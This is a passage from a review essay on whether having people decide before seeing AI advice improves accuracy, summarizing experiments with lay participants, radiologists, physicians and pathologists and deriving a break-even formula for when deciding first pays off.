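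Agudo, Liberal and colleagues recorded this kind of change more directly in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024). In their first experiment, 150 people in Spain judged three criminal cases. Each case had seven witness statements that all pointed toward guilt or all toward innocence, although two were somewhat ambiguous. A fictitious AI then rated the probability of guilt as high or low. It agreed with the witnesses in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third.

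The decide-first group rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low, then saw the AI's rating and confirmed or changed it. The other group saw the AI's rating first and confirmed or changed it, then gave their own verdict with the rating no longer on the screen.

In the third case, 66 percent of the decide-first group gave the right verdict before seeing the AI's rating, while 37 percent of the other group gave the right verdict after seeing it. But this compares people who hadn't yet received bad advice with people who had. After the decide-first group saw the rating, 43 percent gave the right verdict, compared with 34 percent of the other group when they confirmed or changed their verdicts. That 9-point gap could easily be due to chance, because with about 75 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only gaps of roughly 20 points or more.

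Most people in the decide-first group who answered wrongly chose "medium" rather than the AI's answer. Of the 74 people in the group, 32 finished with the right answer and 10 with the AI's, so the other 32 must have chosen "medium". Some may have chosen it from the start, but others had probably rated the defendant's guilt as low and then compromised after seeing the AI's high rating. On a three-point scale with a clear right answer, that compromise counts as an error.

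In the second experiment, the researchers gave nine cases to 260 Spanish speakers from several countries and removed the ambiguous witness statements. The AI was wrong in three of the cases. Participants gave their own verdicts on a finer scale, from 0 to 100.

Seeing wrong AI advice moved people's verdicts toward it, even when the evidence was easy to read. When the witnesses pointed to innocence and the AI pointed to guilt, people who had not yet seen the AI's rating put the probability of guilt at an average of 18, compared with 28 among people who had seen it. When the witnesses pointed to guilt and the AI to innocence, the averages were 80 for people who had not yet seen the rating and 71 for those who had.

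The advantage of deciding first disappeared again once everyone had seen the AI's rating and confirmed or changed it. At that point, 31 percent of the decide-first group and 30 percent of the other group were right in all three cases. About a fifth of the decide-first group and a quarter of the other group accepted the AI's wrong rating at least once, but this difference was not statistically significant.

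The wording of the last step may help explain why the benefit vanished. In the meal task, people who had decided first could update their own answer. In the court task, they had to confirm or modify the AI's answer, as they would with the Spanish prison system's risk tool that inspired the experiment. Even people who had already recorded a verdict were therefore editing the AI's, which brings back some of the influence that deciding first is supposed to remove. The result might have been better if the last screen had started from the person's own verdict.

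The effect of deciding first is less clear for cases the AI rated correctly. In the first experiment, 63 percent of the group that saw the AI's rating first got both of these cases right, compared with 35 percent of the decide-first group before they saw the rating. The second experiment found no significant difference between the groups' own verdicts on such cases. Neither comparison shows whether people who decided first went on to accept the AI's correct rating.

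Even when deciding first didn't improve the final answer, it left a more accurate verdict on record. Agudo and colleagues suggest using the AI for a second opinion and having another person or a committee settle any disagreement. In the third case of their first experiment, such a reviewer would have seen an independent human verdict that was right two thirds of the time. If everyone had seen the AI's rating first, there would have been no independent verdict to review.

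### When the help is always right

In *Thinking Twice*, Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026) found a much larger benefit with ChatGPT. They gave 130 people in the United Kingdom two well-known puzzles, each with five possible answers. In the usual version of the first puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents. The tempting answer, 10 cents, is wrong because the bat would then cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20.

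The other was the Monty Hall problem, in which a contestant chooses one of three doors, one of which hides a prize. The host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door with nothing behind it and lets the contestant switch. Switching wins two times out of three, but many people think it makes no difference.

Fifty people solved the puzzles alone. Another 41 could open any of three prewritten ChatGPT prompts while they worked. The remaining 39 could answer alone first, and almost all did. They then saw the puzzle again with the same prompts available.

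People who worked on the puzzles alone gave the right answer 33 percent of the time. Those who had ChatGPT available from the start were right 49 percent of the time. For those who tried alone before getting ChatGPT, 67 percent of final answers were right. Only 38 percent of their initial answers were right, so they were not much better at the puzzles to begin with.

ChatGPT's responses were always accurate, so people who opened more prompts got more good advice. The 39 people in the decide-first group opened 52 prompts, while the 41 in the other group opened only 26. At least 15 people in the other group never opened one. They ignored help that was one click away, rather than seeing the AI's answer and relying on it too much, as people can in an advice-first workflow.

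Hussein Keke and colleagues explain their results with Pennycook's three-stage model, in which people start to reason when they notice a conflict between answers. But participants couldn't see that ChatGPT disagreed with them until they had opened a prompt, so this disagreement can't explain why they opened the first prompt. Trying the puzzle may have left them unsure of their answer, or they may have wanted something new to do when the same puzzle appeared again.

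The second appearance also gave them another chance to solve it. No group answered twice without ChatGPT, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from the extra attempt. The researchers also excluded 17 people whose accounts of using ChatGPT didn't match their clicks. That's a reasonable attention check, but an awkward one because ChatGPT use was among the things being measured.

This experiment is good evidence that making a first attempt can lead people to use helpful advice they would otherwise have ignored. It doesn't show that they would resist bad advice. If some of ChatGPT's responses had been wrong, people who opened twice as many prompts might have been misled more often.

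### How much people know when they first judge

A first judgment may offer little protection if people make it before seeing much evidence. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) studied AI summaries of Amazon customer reviews in *First Impressions*. Their experiment varied what people knew by the time the summary appeared. Everyone rated each product before seeing the summary, so the experiment doesn't compare deciding first with seeing the AI first.

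The researchers showed 278 people in the United States a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags. Participants rated each product on a five-point scale after reading the seller's description. They then read either an AI summary or four customer reviews and rated the product again. Finally, they read whichever they hadn't seen and gave a third rating. The researchers had edited real summaries to make a positive and a negative version of each, so the summary sometimes contradicted the reviews.

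When the summary came straight after the seller's description, it moved people's attitudes toward the product by an average of about 0.9 points in the summary's direction, even though they had already recorded an opinion. When people had already read the customer reviews, the summary moved their attitudes by about 0.4 points. The reviews had about the same influence whether they came before or after the summary.

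Anchoring is only one possible explanation for why the summary had more influence on people who saw it early. A summary of reviews contains less new information for someone who has just read some reviews, so a sensible person would also give it less weight after reading them. The products had no correct ratings, so the experiment can't show that people whose ratings moved further made more mistakes.

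People often didn't realize how much the summary affected them. It shifted their ratings more than the reviews did in about 28 percent of cases, but they ranked it as more helpful than the reviews in only about 16 percent. Wang and colleagues could detect this because they recorded a rating at every stage.

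## What happens when professionals decide first?

Professionals who decide first often keep their first judgment, even when the AI is more accurate. This keeps them from following some wrong advice, but also some correct advice. In most comparisons, their final accuracy is about the same whether they decide before or after seeing the advice. The main exception is a pair of experiments in Italy in which professionals did better when they saw the advice first, by a wide margin in one case. Most of the studies involved fewer than 30 professionals, and none took place during real patient care.

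### What a red triangle adds

Fogliato and colleagues had the veterinary radiologists at Mars each read 40 X-rays, chosen partly because other experts disagreed about them. Eleven saw the tool's output from the start, and eight decided before seeing it. The researchers balanced the groups for experience, with a median of nine years in each.

When the tool flagged a finding, the advice-first group reported it 71 percent of the time and the decide-first group 65 percent. If the order made no difference, a gap that large would still turn up by chance about 7 times in 100. That met the researchers' standard for significance, which was lenient. When the tool didn't flag a finding, the groups reported it about equally often (7 and 8 percent).

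A radiologist who agrees with a flag may have reached the same conclusion without it. To isolate the flag's influence, Fogliato and colleagues compared findings that the tool rated just below and just above the 60 percent threshold for flagging. A finding rated at 59 percent is almost as likely to be present as one rated at 61 percent, but only the second gets a red triangle. If radiologists report the second much more often, the triangle is probably the reason. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

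The chance that a radiologist would report a finding jumped at the threshold by 24 percentage points in the advice-first group and by 11 in the decide-first group. The raw figures show a similar pattern. The advice-first group reported 20 percent of the findings the tool rated just below the threshold and 48 percent of those just above it, compared with 25 and 40 percent in the decide-first group.

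The decide-first group's reports jumped 11 points at the threshold, which is odd because these radiologists made nearly all their judgments before any triangle appeared. They changed only 70 of their 10,560 judgments, or about 5 percent of those on which they had disagreed with the tool. In 47 of the changes, they added a finding that the tool had flagged, enough to raise the share of flagged findings they reported by about 4 points, from roughly 61 to 65 percent. Unless the changes clustered near the threshold, the rest of the jump probably comes from the X-rays. With only 40 images, the findings just above the threshold may have been easier to see than those just below it. Both groups read the same images, so the 13-point difference between their jumps is a better measure of anchoring than either jump alone.

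The anchoring was mostly on less serious findings. Mars's lead radiologist had classified some findings as critical, meaning the animal would need immediate care. When the tool flagged a critical finding, the two groups reported it about equally often (67 percent for advice-first and 65 percent for decide-first). For other flagged findings, the figures were 76 percent for advice-first and 65 percent for decide-first. Radiologists may look more carefully for themselves when a mistake could be fatal. However, the researchers thought of this analysis only after seeing the main results.

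Seeing the flags early did little for accuracy. The advice-first group was right on 91 percent of all findings and the decide-first group on 90 percent, while the tool alone was right on 94 percent. The early flags helped when they were right and hurt when they were wrong. On the findings that radiologists tend to agree about, where the expert panel's verdict is most reliable, accuracy was as follows:

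| | Advice-first | Decide-first |
|---|---|---|
| Tool right | 96% | 94% |
| Tool wrong | 62% | 66% |

Which order comes out ahead therefore depends on how often the tool is wrong.

Radiologists who saw the flags early also agreed more with one another. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.55, compared with 0.49 for those who decided first. A clinic might welcome the consistency, though some of it may come from the radiologists following the same tool.

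### A tool that feels slower and less useful

Deciding first didn't take longer, though Fogliato and colleagues had expected it to. The median time per image was 152 seconds in the advice-first group and 139 seconds in the decide-first group, and the averages were almost identical (189 and 191 seconds). But the fastest radiologist averaged just over a minute per image and the slowest more than six, so a real difference could have been missed in groups this small. Radiologists who decided first often spent little time on the tool's output after revealing it.

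They still felt that the tool slowed them down. On average, they rated it 2.5 out of 7 for making them faster, while the advice-first group rated it 4.2. They found it useful for 17 percent of the images, compared with 36 percent in the advice-first group. This difference in percentages grew from less than 10 percentage points on the first five images to as much as 30 on the last five.

The low ratings may be fair, because someone who has already answered can benefit from the tool only by changing the answer or feeling surer of it, and these radiologists rarely changed their answers. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that the second step works like an interruption, because it makes people reopen a task they have just finished. Either way, a clinic may struggle to keep using a tool that its staff think wastes their time.

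The advice-first group seemed to take disagreement with the tool more seriously. When these radiologists reported a finding that the tool hadn't flagged, they said they would consult a colleague 11 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent in the decide-first group. For critical findings, the figures were 22 and 9 percent. If early advice prompts people to get help with doubtful cases, it has an advantage that the accuracy figures don't measure. But some radiologists never asked for a second opinion, so a few individuals could account for the difference.

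The task was also simpler than the radiologists' normal work. They had one image per dog and no medical history, and they knew no animal's treatment depended on their answers.

### Physicians and GPT-4

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders among 70 US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine. The AI was GPT-4 with custom instructions for working through a diagnosis with a doctor.

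Each physician had an hour to complete up to six written cases, each based on a real patient's history, examination and test results. For each case, they listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose a final diagnosis and proposed up to three next steps. Two other physicians graded the answers on a 19-point scale without knowing which group each answer came from.

The 43 physicians in the decide-first group worked out their answers with ordinary resources such as Google and the medical reference UpToDate. They then pasted the case and their answers into the AI system, which gave its own analysis and a table comparing its analysis with theirs, including a short critique of each diagnosis. They then had to keep or revise their answers. The 27 physicians in the advice-first group pasted in the case and could use the AI from the start.

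The decide-first group averaged 75 percent before seeing the AI's analysis and 82 percent afterwards. The advice-first group averaged 85 percent. The AI's answers averaged 87 percent, with a median of about 90.

The 3-point gap between the two orders could easily be due to chance. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.7 points in favor of deciding first to 7.6 points in favor of seeing the advice first. Everett and colleagues planned the trial to detect a gap of 10 points, so the result doesn't show that the two orders are equally good.

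The advice-first group scored significantly higher, by 8.9 percent, on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer that would most directly affect a patient. These parts carry only 4 of the 19 points, so the gap is about a third of a point per case. The groups did equally well at giving evidence for and against each diagnosis. The result for diagnosis and next steps comes from one of several secondary comparisons in a trial that the researchers call exploratory, so it needs repeating before anyone designs a hospital system around it.

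These physicians changed their answers far more readily than the veterinary radiologists. After the decide-first group saw the AI's analysis, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of 146 cases and fell in 12. Twenty-nine of the 52 increases were two points or more, while 11 of the 12 decreases were one point.

One likely reason is that the AI explained its answers and criticized the physicians' reasoning, while the radiologists at Mars saw only a percentage and a triangle. This fits Yaniv and Kleinberger's explanation of why people discount advice. The AI also offered five diagnoses and seven next steps, and the physicians needed only three of each, so they could choose improvements from a longer list. Some physicians might also have improved their answers on a second look without AI, but the trial didn't test this.

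The groups differed in more than the order. The decide-first group saw the comparison table automatically, while the advice-first group could choose whether to see it. The AI's advice also changed, because its supposedly independent analysis shifted toward the answers the decide-first physicians had typed in.

Cases took an average of 688 seconds in the decide-first group and 631 seconds in the advice-first group, a difference that could be due to chance. Six physicians in the decide-first group didn't follow the procedure on every case. Some, for example, pasted in the case without their own answers. Without these six, the decide-first average rises to 723 seconds, a minute and a half longer than the advice-first average, and the difference becomes statistically significant. Excluding them makes the groups less comparable, since nobody knows which advice-first physicians would also have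 failed to follow the decide-first procedure. Still, 723 seconds is probably closer to the time deciding first takes when people do it properly.

Unlike the radiologists at Mars, the physicians liked the system whether they used it before or after making their own judgment, and about 95 percent of each group said they would use it in their daily work. But people who volunteer for a study of AI may be unusually keen on it.

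An earlier trial with the same cases found that access to ordinary GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' scores. Everett and colleagues credit their custom design for the better result in their trial. They may be right, but 32 percent of the physicians in the earlier trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8 percent in theirs, so some of the improvement could come from experience.

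### Experiments that favor seeing the advice first

Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023), in *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes*, report two experiments with simulated AI advice. In the first, 12 radiologists looked for abnormalities in 240 knee MRI scans. The advice was right 80 percent of the time. Each radiologist decided first on half of the scans and saw the advice first on the other half. For half of the scans in each order, the advice came with a heatmap of the regions that had supposedly influenced the AI most.

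In the second experiment, 44 cardiology residents and specialists interpreted 20 electrocardiograms (ECGs), with advice that was right 70 percent of the time. Here 21 people decided first and 23 saw the advice first. Everyone later saw a written explanation and could revise again. The share of correct diagnoses was:

| | Knee MRI, less expert | Knee MRI, more expert | ECG, novices | ECG, experts |
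|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77% | 81% | 45% | 66% |
| Decide-first, no explanation | 84% | 85% | 63% | 68% |
| Advice-first, no explanation | 81% | 85% | 83% | 82% |
| Decide-first, with explanation | 73% | 80% | 67% | 69% |
| Advice-first, with explanation | 83% | 86% | 82% | 82% |

Seeing the advice first had a statistically significant advantage in both experiments, but in the knee experiment the advantage came entirely from the scans with heatmaps. People who decided first did no better on those scans than people with no AI, and the less expert radiologists did worse. On scans without heatmaps, deciding first worked as well as seeing the advice first, or slightly better. Cabitza and colleagues found that the heatmaps made radiologists more willing to trust the AI whether it was right or wrong.

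The ECG result is much larger and harder to believe. Novices diagnosed 45 percent of cases correctly alone and 83 percent with an AI that was right in 70 percent. Even if they accepted every correct diagnosis from the AI, they must also have been right in about 43 percent of the cases it got wrong. That is close to their 45 percent accuracy alone across all cases, so the wrong advice would have done them almost no harm.

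Missing answers might explain part of it. The researchers collected 1,352 responses out of a possible 2,180, so some people apparently skipped cases or stopped early. The researchers had the AI give correct advice in each of the first five cases to avoid a bad first impression. If more people in the advice-first group stopped early, that group's answers would have come disproportionately from cases where the AI was right.

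Cabitza and colleagues expected early advice to bias people, but it seemed to help, and they offer two explanations. People who decide first may become attached to their answer, or complacent when the AI agrees with it. Or the AI's answer may replace a doctor's gut reaction, leaving the doctor free to examine that answer critically. The second explanation resembles the scrutiny in Rader and colleagues' age-guessing studies, although there it led people away from good answers. Neither experiment tested these explanations.

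Despite their results, the researchers recommend having doctors decide first when a hospital starts using an AI system, and again at regular intervals. The recorded first judgments would show whether doctors were losing their skills and how much the AI was changing their decisions.

### How often professionals give way

In *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?* (2025), Chen, Liu and colleagues asked eight radiologists to diagnose prostate cancer from MRI scans and checked their answers against biopsy results. In the first round, the radiologists judged each of 75 cases alone, then saw the AI's prediction and gave a final answer. On average, each radiologist disagreed with the AI on 22.6 cases and changed their answer on 4.6 of them, or 20 percent. Their accuracy rose from 63.2 to 66.2 percent, while the AI alone was 69.3 percent accurate.

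Overruling the AI hurt the radiologists' accuracy less than it might seem. In the 18 cases where they did so, they were right 44 percent of the time and the AI 56 percent. Accepting the AI's answer in all 18 would have given them only about two more correct diagnoses out of 75.

In a second round, at least 30 days later, the same radiologists read 100 cases with the AI's prediction visible from the start. On the 50 cases repeated from the first round, they were right 64.7 percent of the time, compared with 65.7 percent when they had decided first. They took a median of 116 seconds per case instead of 145, although they had more practice by then.

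This study also changed more than the order. Before the second round, the researchers told each radiologist how accurate they had been alone and with the AI's help, and how accurate the AI had been by itself. Learning that the AI was more accurate should have encouraged them to follow it, so it is surprising that the feedback and the early advice together did not improve accuracy.

Chen and colleagues also combined the eight radiologists' answers by majority vote. In the first round, the radiologists decided before seeing the AI's predictions. The majority vote of their answers after seeing the predictions was right in 73.3 percent of cases, compared with 69.3 percent for the AI alone. In the second round, the vote was right in 75 of 100 cases and the AI was right in 76. The rounds used different cases, so they can only be compared loosely, but the results fit the statistical argument for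 independent opinions.

An older comparison also suggests that people are swayed less by advice when they see it after considering the case themselves. Barinov, Jairaj and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of Data Presentation on Physician Performance Utilizing Artificial Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, studied software that helps radiologists judge breast ultrasound images. According to O'Connor, in *Is a sequential or independent decision-support AI workflow more effective?*, three radiologists read 500 images both ways, seeing the software's output either immediately or after analyzing the image. Their answers stayed significantly closer to their unaided readings when they analyzed the image first. Seeing the output immediately made the radiologists more consistent with one another, as it did at Mars.

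Barinov, who worked for the vendor Koios Medical, and colleagues saw strong confirmation bias when radiologists decided before seeing the software's output. They point out that this matters for study design as well as for clinics. A company that tests its software only on radiologists who have already answered may measure a smaller effect than the software would have in a clinic that shows its output immediately.

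### When the advice is wrong on purpose

Wrong advice can mislead even very experienced radiologists. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82 to 46 percent among the most experienced radiologists and from 80 to 20 percent among the least experienced.

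Advice can also affect where radiologists look. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study in which radiologists found 71 percent of cancers, but only 39 percent when the AI wrongly indicated that there was none. They also spent less time looking at those cancers. Deciding first might help with this in particular, because radiologists have to search the image before learning that the AI found nothing. However, neither experiment included a decide-first group.

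AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a study led by Filippo Pesapane, a radiologist at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms without AI, then with AI, and finally with AI and heatmaps, with at least a month between rounds. The researchers secretly altered 30 percent of the AI's scores by one category on a scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists saw half of the altered scores before making their own judgment and half afterwards.

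Without heatmaps, they followed the wrong score in 65 of 180 cases (36.1 percent) when they saw it first and in 61 of 180 (33.9 percent) when they had already decided. This difference of four cases is no evidence that deciding first protected them, especially since the comparison is biased in favor of deciding first. Only the second count leaves out people who would have made the same mistake without the AI. The researchers still suggest that a safer workflow may require recording an unaided reading.

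These radiologists gave up correct answers much more readily than the veterinary radiologists changed any answer, perhaps because their disagreements were smaller. Moving a score by one category is a smaller change than switching from "absent" to "present", which a veterinary radiologist has to do to give way. Yaniv and Milyavsky likewise found that people gave more weight to opinions close to their own.

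Radiologists followed fewer of the wrong scores when they had heatmaps, about 17 percent in either order. This was the opposite of what happened with the knee scans. But the radiologists always used the heatmaps in the last round, so practice may have contributed to the drop. AuntMinnieEurope also notes that half of the mammograms showed cancer and that the AI was wrong far more often than a real product would be. The results therefore don't measure how often radiologists make these mistakes in screening.

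### Pathologists against the clock

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images of tissue, first without AI and then two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images had a 10-second time limit. The first round shows what the experts thought without AI, which most advice-first experiments can't show. But the study differs from the usual decide-first workflow, because in the second round the experts saw the AI's estimate together with the image and may have forgotten their earlier answers.

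The AI reduced the experts' average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without time pressure, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But direct DNA sequencing requires a sample with at least 25 percent tumor cells, and in 67 of 560 cases an expert's estimate moved to the AI's side of that threshold. In 38 of those cases, the expert's first estimate had been on the correct side.

These results are compatible, because an estimate can move closer to the truth and still end up on the wrong side of a cutoff. Suppose 30 percent of the cells in a sample are tumor cells, and a pathologist first estimates 45 percent. The AI estimates 20 percent, and the pathologist settles on 24. The error has shrunk from 15 points to 6, but the pathologist now wrongly thinks the sample has too few tumor cells for sequencing.

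Harmful moves were equally common with and without time pressure, at 19 of 280 estimates in each condition. But time pressure seemed to make them worse, with an average error of 27.8 points compared with 19.4 without it. The experts also relied on the AI somewhat more when they had to hurry, while those with more professional experience relied on it less.

Rosbach and colleagues estimate that the experts gave the AI's answer a weight of 44 percent and their own earlier answer 55 percent. People typically give another person's advice only 20 to 30 percent, but the study's method probably exaggerates the AI's influence. Even if the experts had ignored the AI and just looked at each image again, some of their estimates would have moved toward the AI's, either by chance or because the new estimate and the AI's were both closer to the truth. Some of the 38 harmful moves would also have happened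 without the AI's influence. A group that repeated the task without AI would have shown how many to expect.

### Why the results conflict

The studies that allow a comparison of final accuracy in both orders give these results:

| | Decide-first | Advice-first | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog X-rays (Fogliato and colleagues) | 90% | 91% | 94% |
| Written cases (Everett and colleagues) | 82% | 85% | 87% |
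| Prostate MRI, 50 shared cases (Chen and colleagues) | 65.7% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Knee MRI, no heatmap (Cabitza and colleagues) | 84–85% | 81–85% | 80% |
| ECG, no explanation (Cabitza and colleagues) | 63–68% | 82–83% | 70% |

In the first three studies, which used real AI systems, the AI alone scored higher than the professionals, whether they judged first or saw its advice first, although the difference was not statistically significant for the written cases. When the AI is the better judge, people who rarely revise their judgments will lose more by rejecting correct advice than they gain by resisting incorrect advice. Professionals outscored the AI only in the experiments by Cabitza and colleagues, which used simulated advice. Mistakes in simulated advice may be easier to catch than those of a real system.

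The second step also differed between the two studies. The physicians faced a critique of their own reasoning and had to decide whether to keep or revise each answer. The veterinary radiologists had a list of 33 findings, most of them absent, and could go on to the next image without reconsidering any. This difference in design, more than the difference in profession, may therefore explain why one study had many revisions and the other almost none.

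These findings are less certain because so few radiologists took part. The 10,560 judgments in the decide-first group at Mars came from eight people, so one unusually stubborn radiologist would account for 1,320 of them. The ultrasound study had 500 images but only three radiologists. Adding more images would make the estimates for those three more precise, but we would still learn little about how other radiologists would behave.

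The cases also differed from ordinary work. A written case supplies facts a doctor would normally have to get by questioning and examining the patient, and it may suit a language model trained on similar texts. Several of the studies used unusually difficult cases, or far more cancers or AI errors than doctors would see in a clinic. Participants also spent only a few hours on them at most, or a few sessions spread over weeks. A radiologist who has to record a first judgment thousands of times a year may become quicker and more careless, or learn which of the AI's flags to ignore.

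## When does deciding first raise final accuracy, and when does it lower it?

Deciding first raises final accuracy when the AI is wrong often enough that people avoid more errors by resisting bad advice than they make by rejecting good advice. This is less likely when the AI is more accurate. With a very accurate AI, it may work better to have a fixed rule combine the person's first judgment with the AI's answer, or to let the AI decide some cases and people decide the rest.

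### The break-even point

Suppose that, compared with seeing the advice first, deciding first costs people L percentage points of accuracy on cases the AI gets right and gains them G points on cases it gets wrong. If the AI is right in a share a of all cases, deciding first changes overall accuracy by:

change = (1 − a)G − aL

The change is above zero when G is greater than a(L + G), so deciding first pays only if:

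a < G / (L + G)

For example, on findings that experts rarely disagree about, the veterinary radiologists at Mars who decided first scored 94 percent when the tool was right, compared with 96 percent for those who didn't, so L is 2. When the tool was wrong, they scored 66 percent compared with 62, so G is 4. Deciding first would therefore break even if the tool were right 4/6, or 67 percent, of the time. The Mars tool was right on 94 percent of all findings, and at that rate deciding first would lower accuracy by about 1.6 points.

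These figures only illustrate the method, because they come from 19 people. Fogliato and colleagues give standard errors of 1 point for both accuracies when the tool was right, and of 2 and 4 points when it was wrong. The standard error is therefore about 4.5 points for G, which is larger than G itself, and about 1.4 points for L. If L were 1 and G were 8, which is well within the uncertainty in the data, the break-even point would be 89 percent. If G were 0, deciding first would never raise final accuracy.

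In Buçinca and colleagues' meal task, cognitive forcing had an L of roughly 5 and a G of 19. This puts the break-even point at 79 percent, just above the simulated AI's accuracy of 75 percent.

If L and G stay the same, every improvement in the AI weakens the case for deciding first. But either may change. A better AI may make only the mistakes that people can't spot either, which would shrink G. Or people may trust it so much that they stop checking it, and deciding first would then protect them more when the AI makes one of its rare mistakes. A break-even point measured with one AI system may therefore not hold for its successor.

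### When some mistakes cost more

The formula so far treats all mistakes as equally bad. Suppose instead that each mistake people avoid by deciding first is k times as costly as each mistake they make by rejecting good advice. Deciding first then pays if:

k > aL / ((1 − a)G)

With the Mars figures, k has to be about 8 if the tool is right 94 percent of the time, and about 50 if it is right 99 percent of the time. A hospital might accept values that high if the AI's rare errors were mostly missed cancers and rejecting its good advice mostly led to unnecessary follow-up scans.

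For everyday findings, radiologists seem to see a smaller difference between a miss and a false alarm. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) inferred from follow-up recommendations for chest X-rays that the typical radiologist treated a miss as about twice as bad as a false alarm. The ratio could be much higher for a condition that kills quickly without treatment.

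Deciding first also has to prevent the serious errors in particular. At Mars, whether radiologists decided before or after seeing the AI's output made little difference to how often they reported flagged findings that needed immediate care, so there was little overreliance to prevent in the cases where mistakes mattered most.

### Why people get too little from a good AI

How much accuracy people lose by deciding first depends on how they treat advice that contradicts them. Agarwal and colleagues studied this with 227 professional radiologists and the chest X-rays of 324 past patients. The radiologists estimated the probability of each abnormality and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. Sometimes they saw only the X-ray, and sometimes they also saw an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI, first published in 2019, was trained on about 224,000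 X-rays and had no access to the history. The researchers scored everyone against the verdicts of five experienced chest specialists.

The AI matched the specialists better than 78 percent of the radiologists did. Seeing its predictions moved the radiologists' estimates about 18 percent closer to the AI's but didn't improve their accuracy on average. Seeing the clinical history, however, reduced their average distance from the specialists' verdict by 4 percent.

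The average effect was zero, but the AI helped in some cases and hurt in others. Radiologists did better with the AI when it was confident that an abnormality was absent, and worse when its prediction was intermediate. They also did better with it when they had been unsure themselves, and worse when they had been confident that there was no abnormality.

To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model based on odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't:

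log(final odds) = b × (strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(own odds)

Someone who combined the AI's evidence with their own perfectly would give each a weight of 1 (b and d, respectively), counting only the part of the AI's evidence that was new to them. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26 and their own 0.88, so they relied far too little on the AI's evidence relative to their own.

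For example, suppose a radiologist thinks an abnormality is 30 percent likely, and the AI's evidence would multiply the odds by 8. If all of that evidence were new, she should raise her estimate to 77 percent, but with the estimated weights she raises it to only 45 percent.

A radiologist whose only error was giving the AI too little weight would waste good information, but she would still decide at least as well with the AI as without it. Some estimates got worse because radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own judgment, even though both came largely from the same X-ray. The researchers call this error signal dependence neglect.

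This error can make people move their estimates in the wrong direction. Suppose 15 percent of patients have an abnormality and the AI puts a particular patient's chance at 35 percent. That prediction alone is a reason for concern, but a radiologist who has seen an alarming shadow and estimated 60 percent should lower her estimate, because the AI examined the same shadow and gave a lower number. When the AI's predictions were between 20 and 60 percent, the radiologists on average raised their estimates, while a perfect reasoner would have lowered them, according to the researchers' model.

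Most of these radiologists hadn't given a first answer before seeing the AI's prediction, which makes it harder to blame the low weight on commitment to one. The largest group, 159 people, never saw the same patient twice, so whenever they had the AI's prediction, it was on the screen from the start. Another 33 judged the same patients with and without AI in sessions at least two weeks apart. Only the remaining 35 always judged the cases without AI first, finishing all 50 before starting again with the AI's predictions. The estimates of b and d come from the last two groups, but the AI didn't improve average accuracy across the whole experiment. Showing people the AI's answer first therefore doesn't guarantee that they will use it well, although committing to their own answer may make them more stubborn.

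A second experiment also found that people moved too little toward the AI, but for a different reason. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) had people recruited online judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, with help from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The participants gave the AI's assessments about the right weight but put too much faith in their own information. When they were certain that a statement was false, it was true 29 percent of the time.

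The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If people underrate the AI, evidence of its accuracy should help. If they overrate themselves, they need to see how often their own confident answers turn out to be wrong. A decide-first workflow already records the answers needed for that feedback, but someone must later find out which were correct.

### What agreement is worth

When the AI agrees with a first judgment, people usually keep their answer and become more confident in it. In *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026), 81 people read short descriptions of symptoms, chose one of three diagnoses and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then heard a computer voice recommend a diagnosis. The researchers set it to agree with each participant's choice in four cases and disagree in four.

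Agreement raised confidence by an average of 0.96 points, while disagreement lowered it by only 0.09. The second figure combines a 0.36-point drop among people who kept their diagnosis with a 0.24-point rise among those who switched, who were more confident in the new diagnosis than they had been in the old one. People switched after 46 percent of disagreements, but few became much less confident.

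Soll and colleagues found a similar pattern with numerical estimates. When a good advisor largely agreed with people, their estimates and accuracy hardly changed, but their confidence rose significantly, which the weight of advice doesn't measure. People already tend to be overconfident, and agreement can make that worse.

Still, some increase in confidence is often justified. Imagine 100 yes-or-no cases in which the person is right 70 percent of the time, the AI is right 80 percent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated:

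| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 56 | 14 |
| Person wrong | 24 | 6 |

The person and the AI agree in 62 of 100 cases, and both are right in 56 of those. Someone who learns that the AI agrees should therefore raise their confidence from 70 to 90 percent. Disagreement should lower it to 37 percent, because the person is right in only 14 of the 38 cases of disagreement. If people respond strongly to agreement but barely to disagreement, they will be overconfident even with an excellent AI.

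Agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is right when the person and the AI tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each is as accurate as before, but they are both wrong in 15 cases instead of 6. They now agree in 80 cases and are right in 65 of them, so agreement justifies only 81 percent confidence. If the AI merely repeated the person's answer, agreement would justify no increase in confidence. Agreement is usually stronger evidence when there are many possible answers, because when both are wrong, they will often choose different wrong answers.

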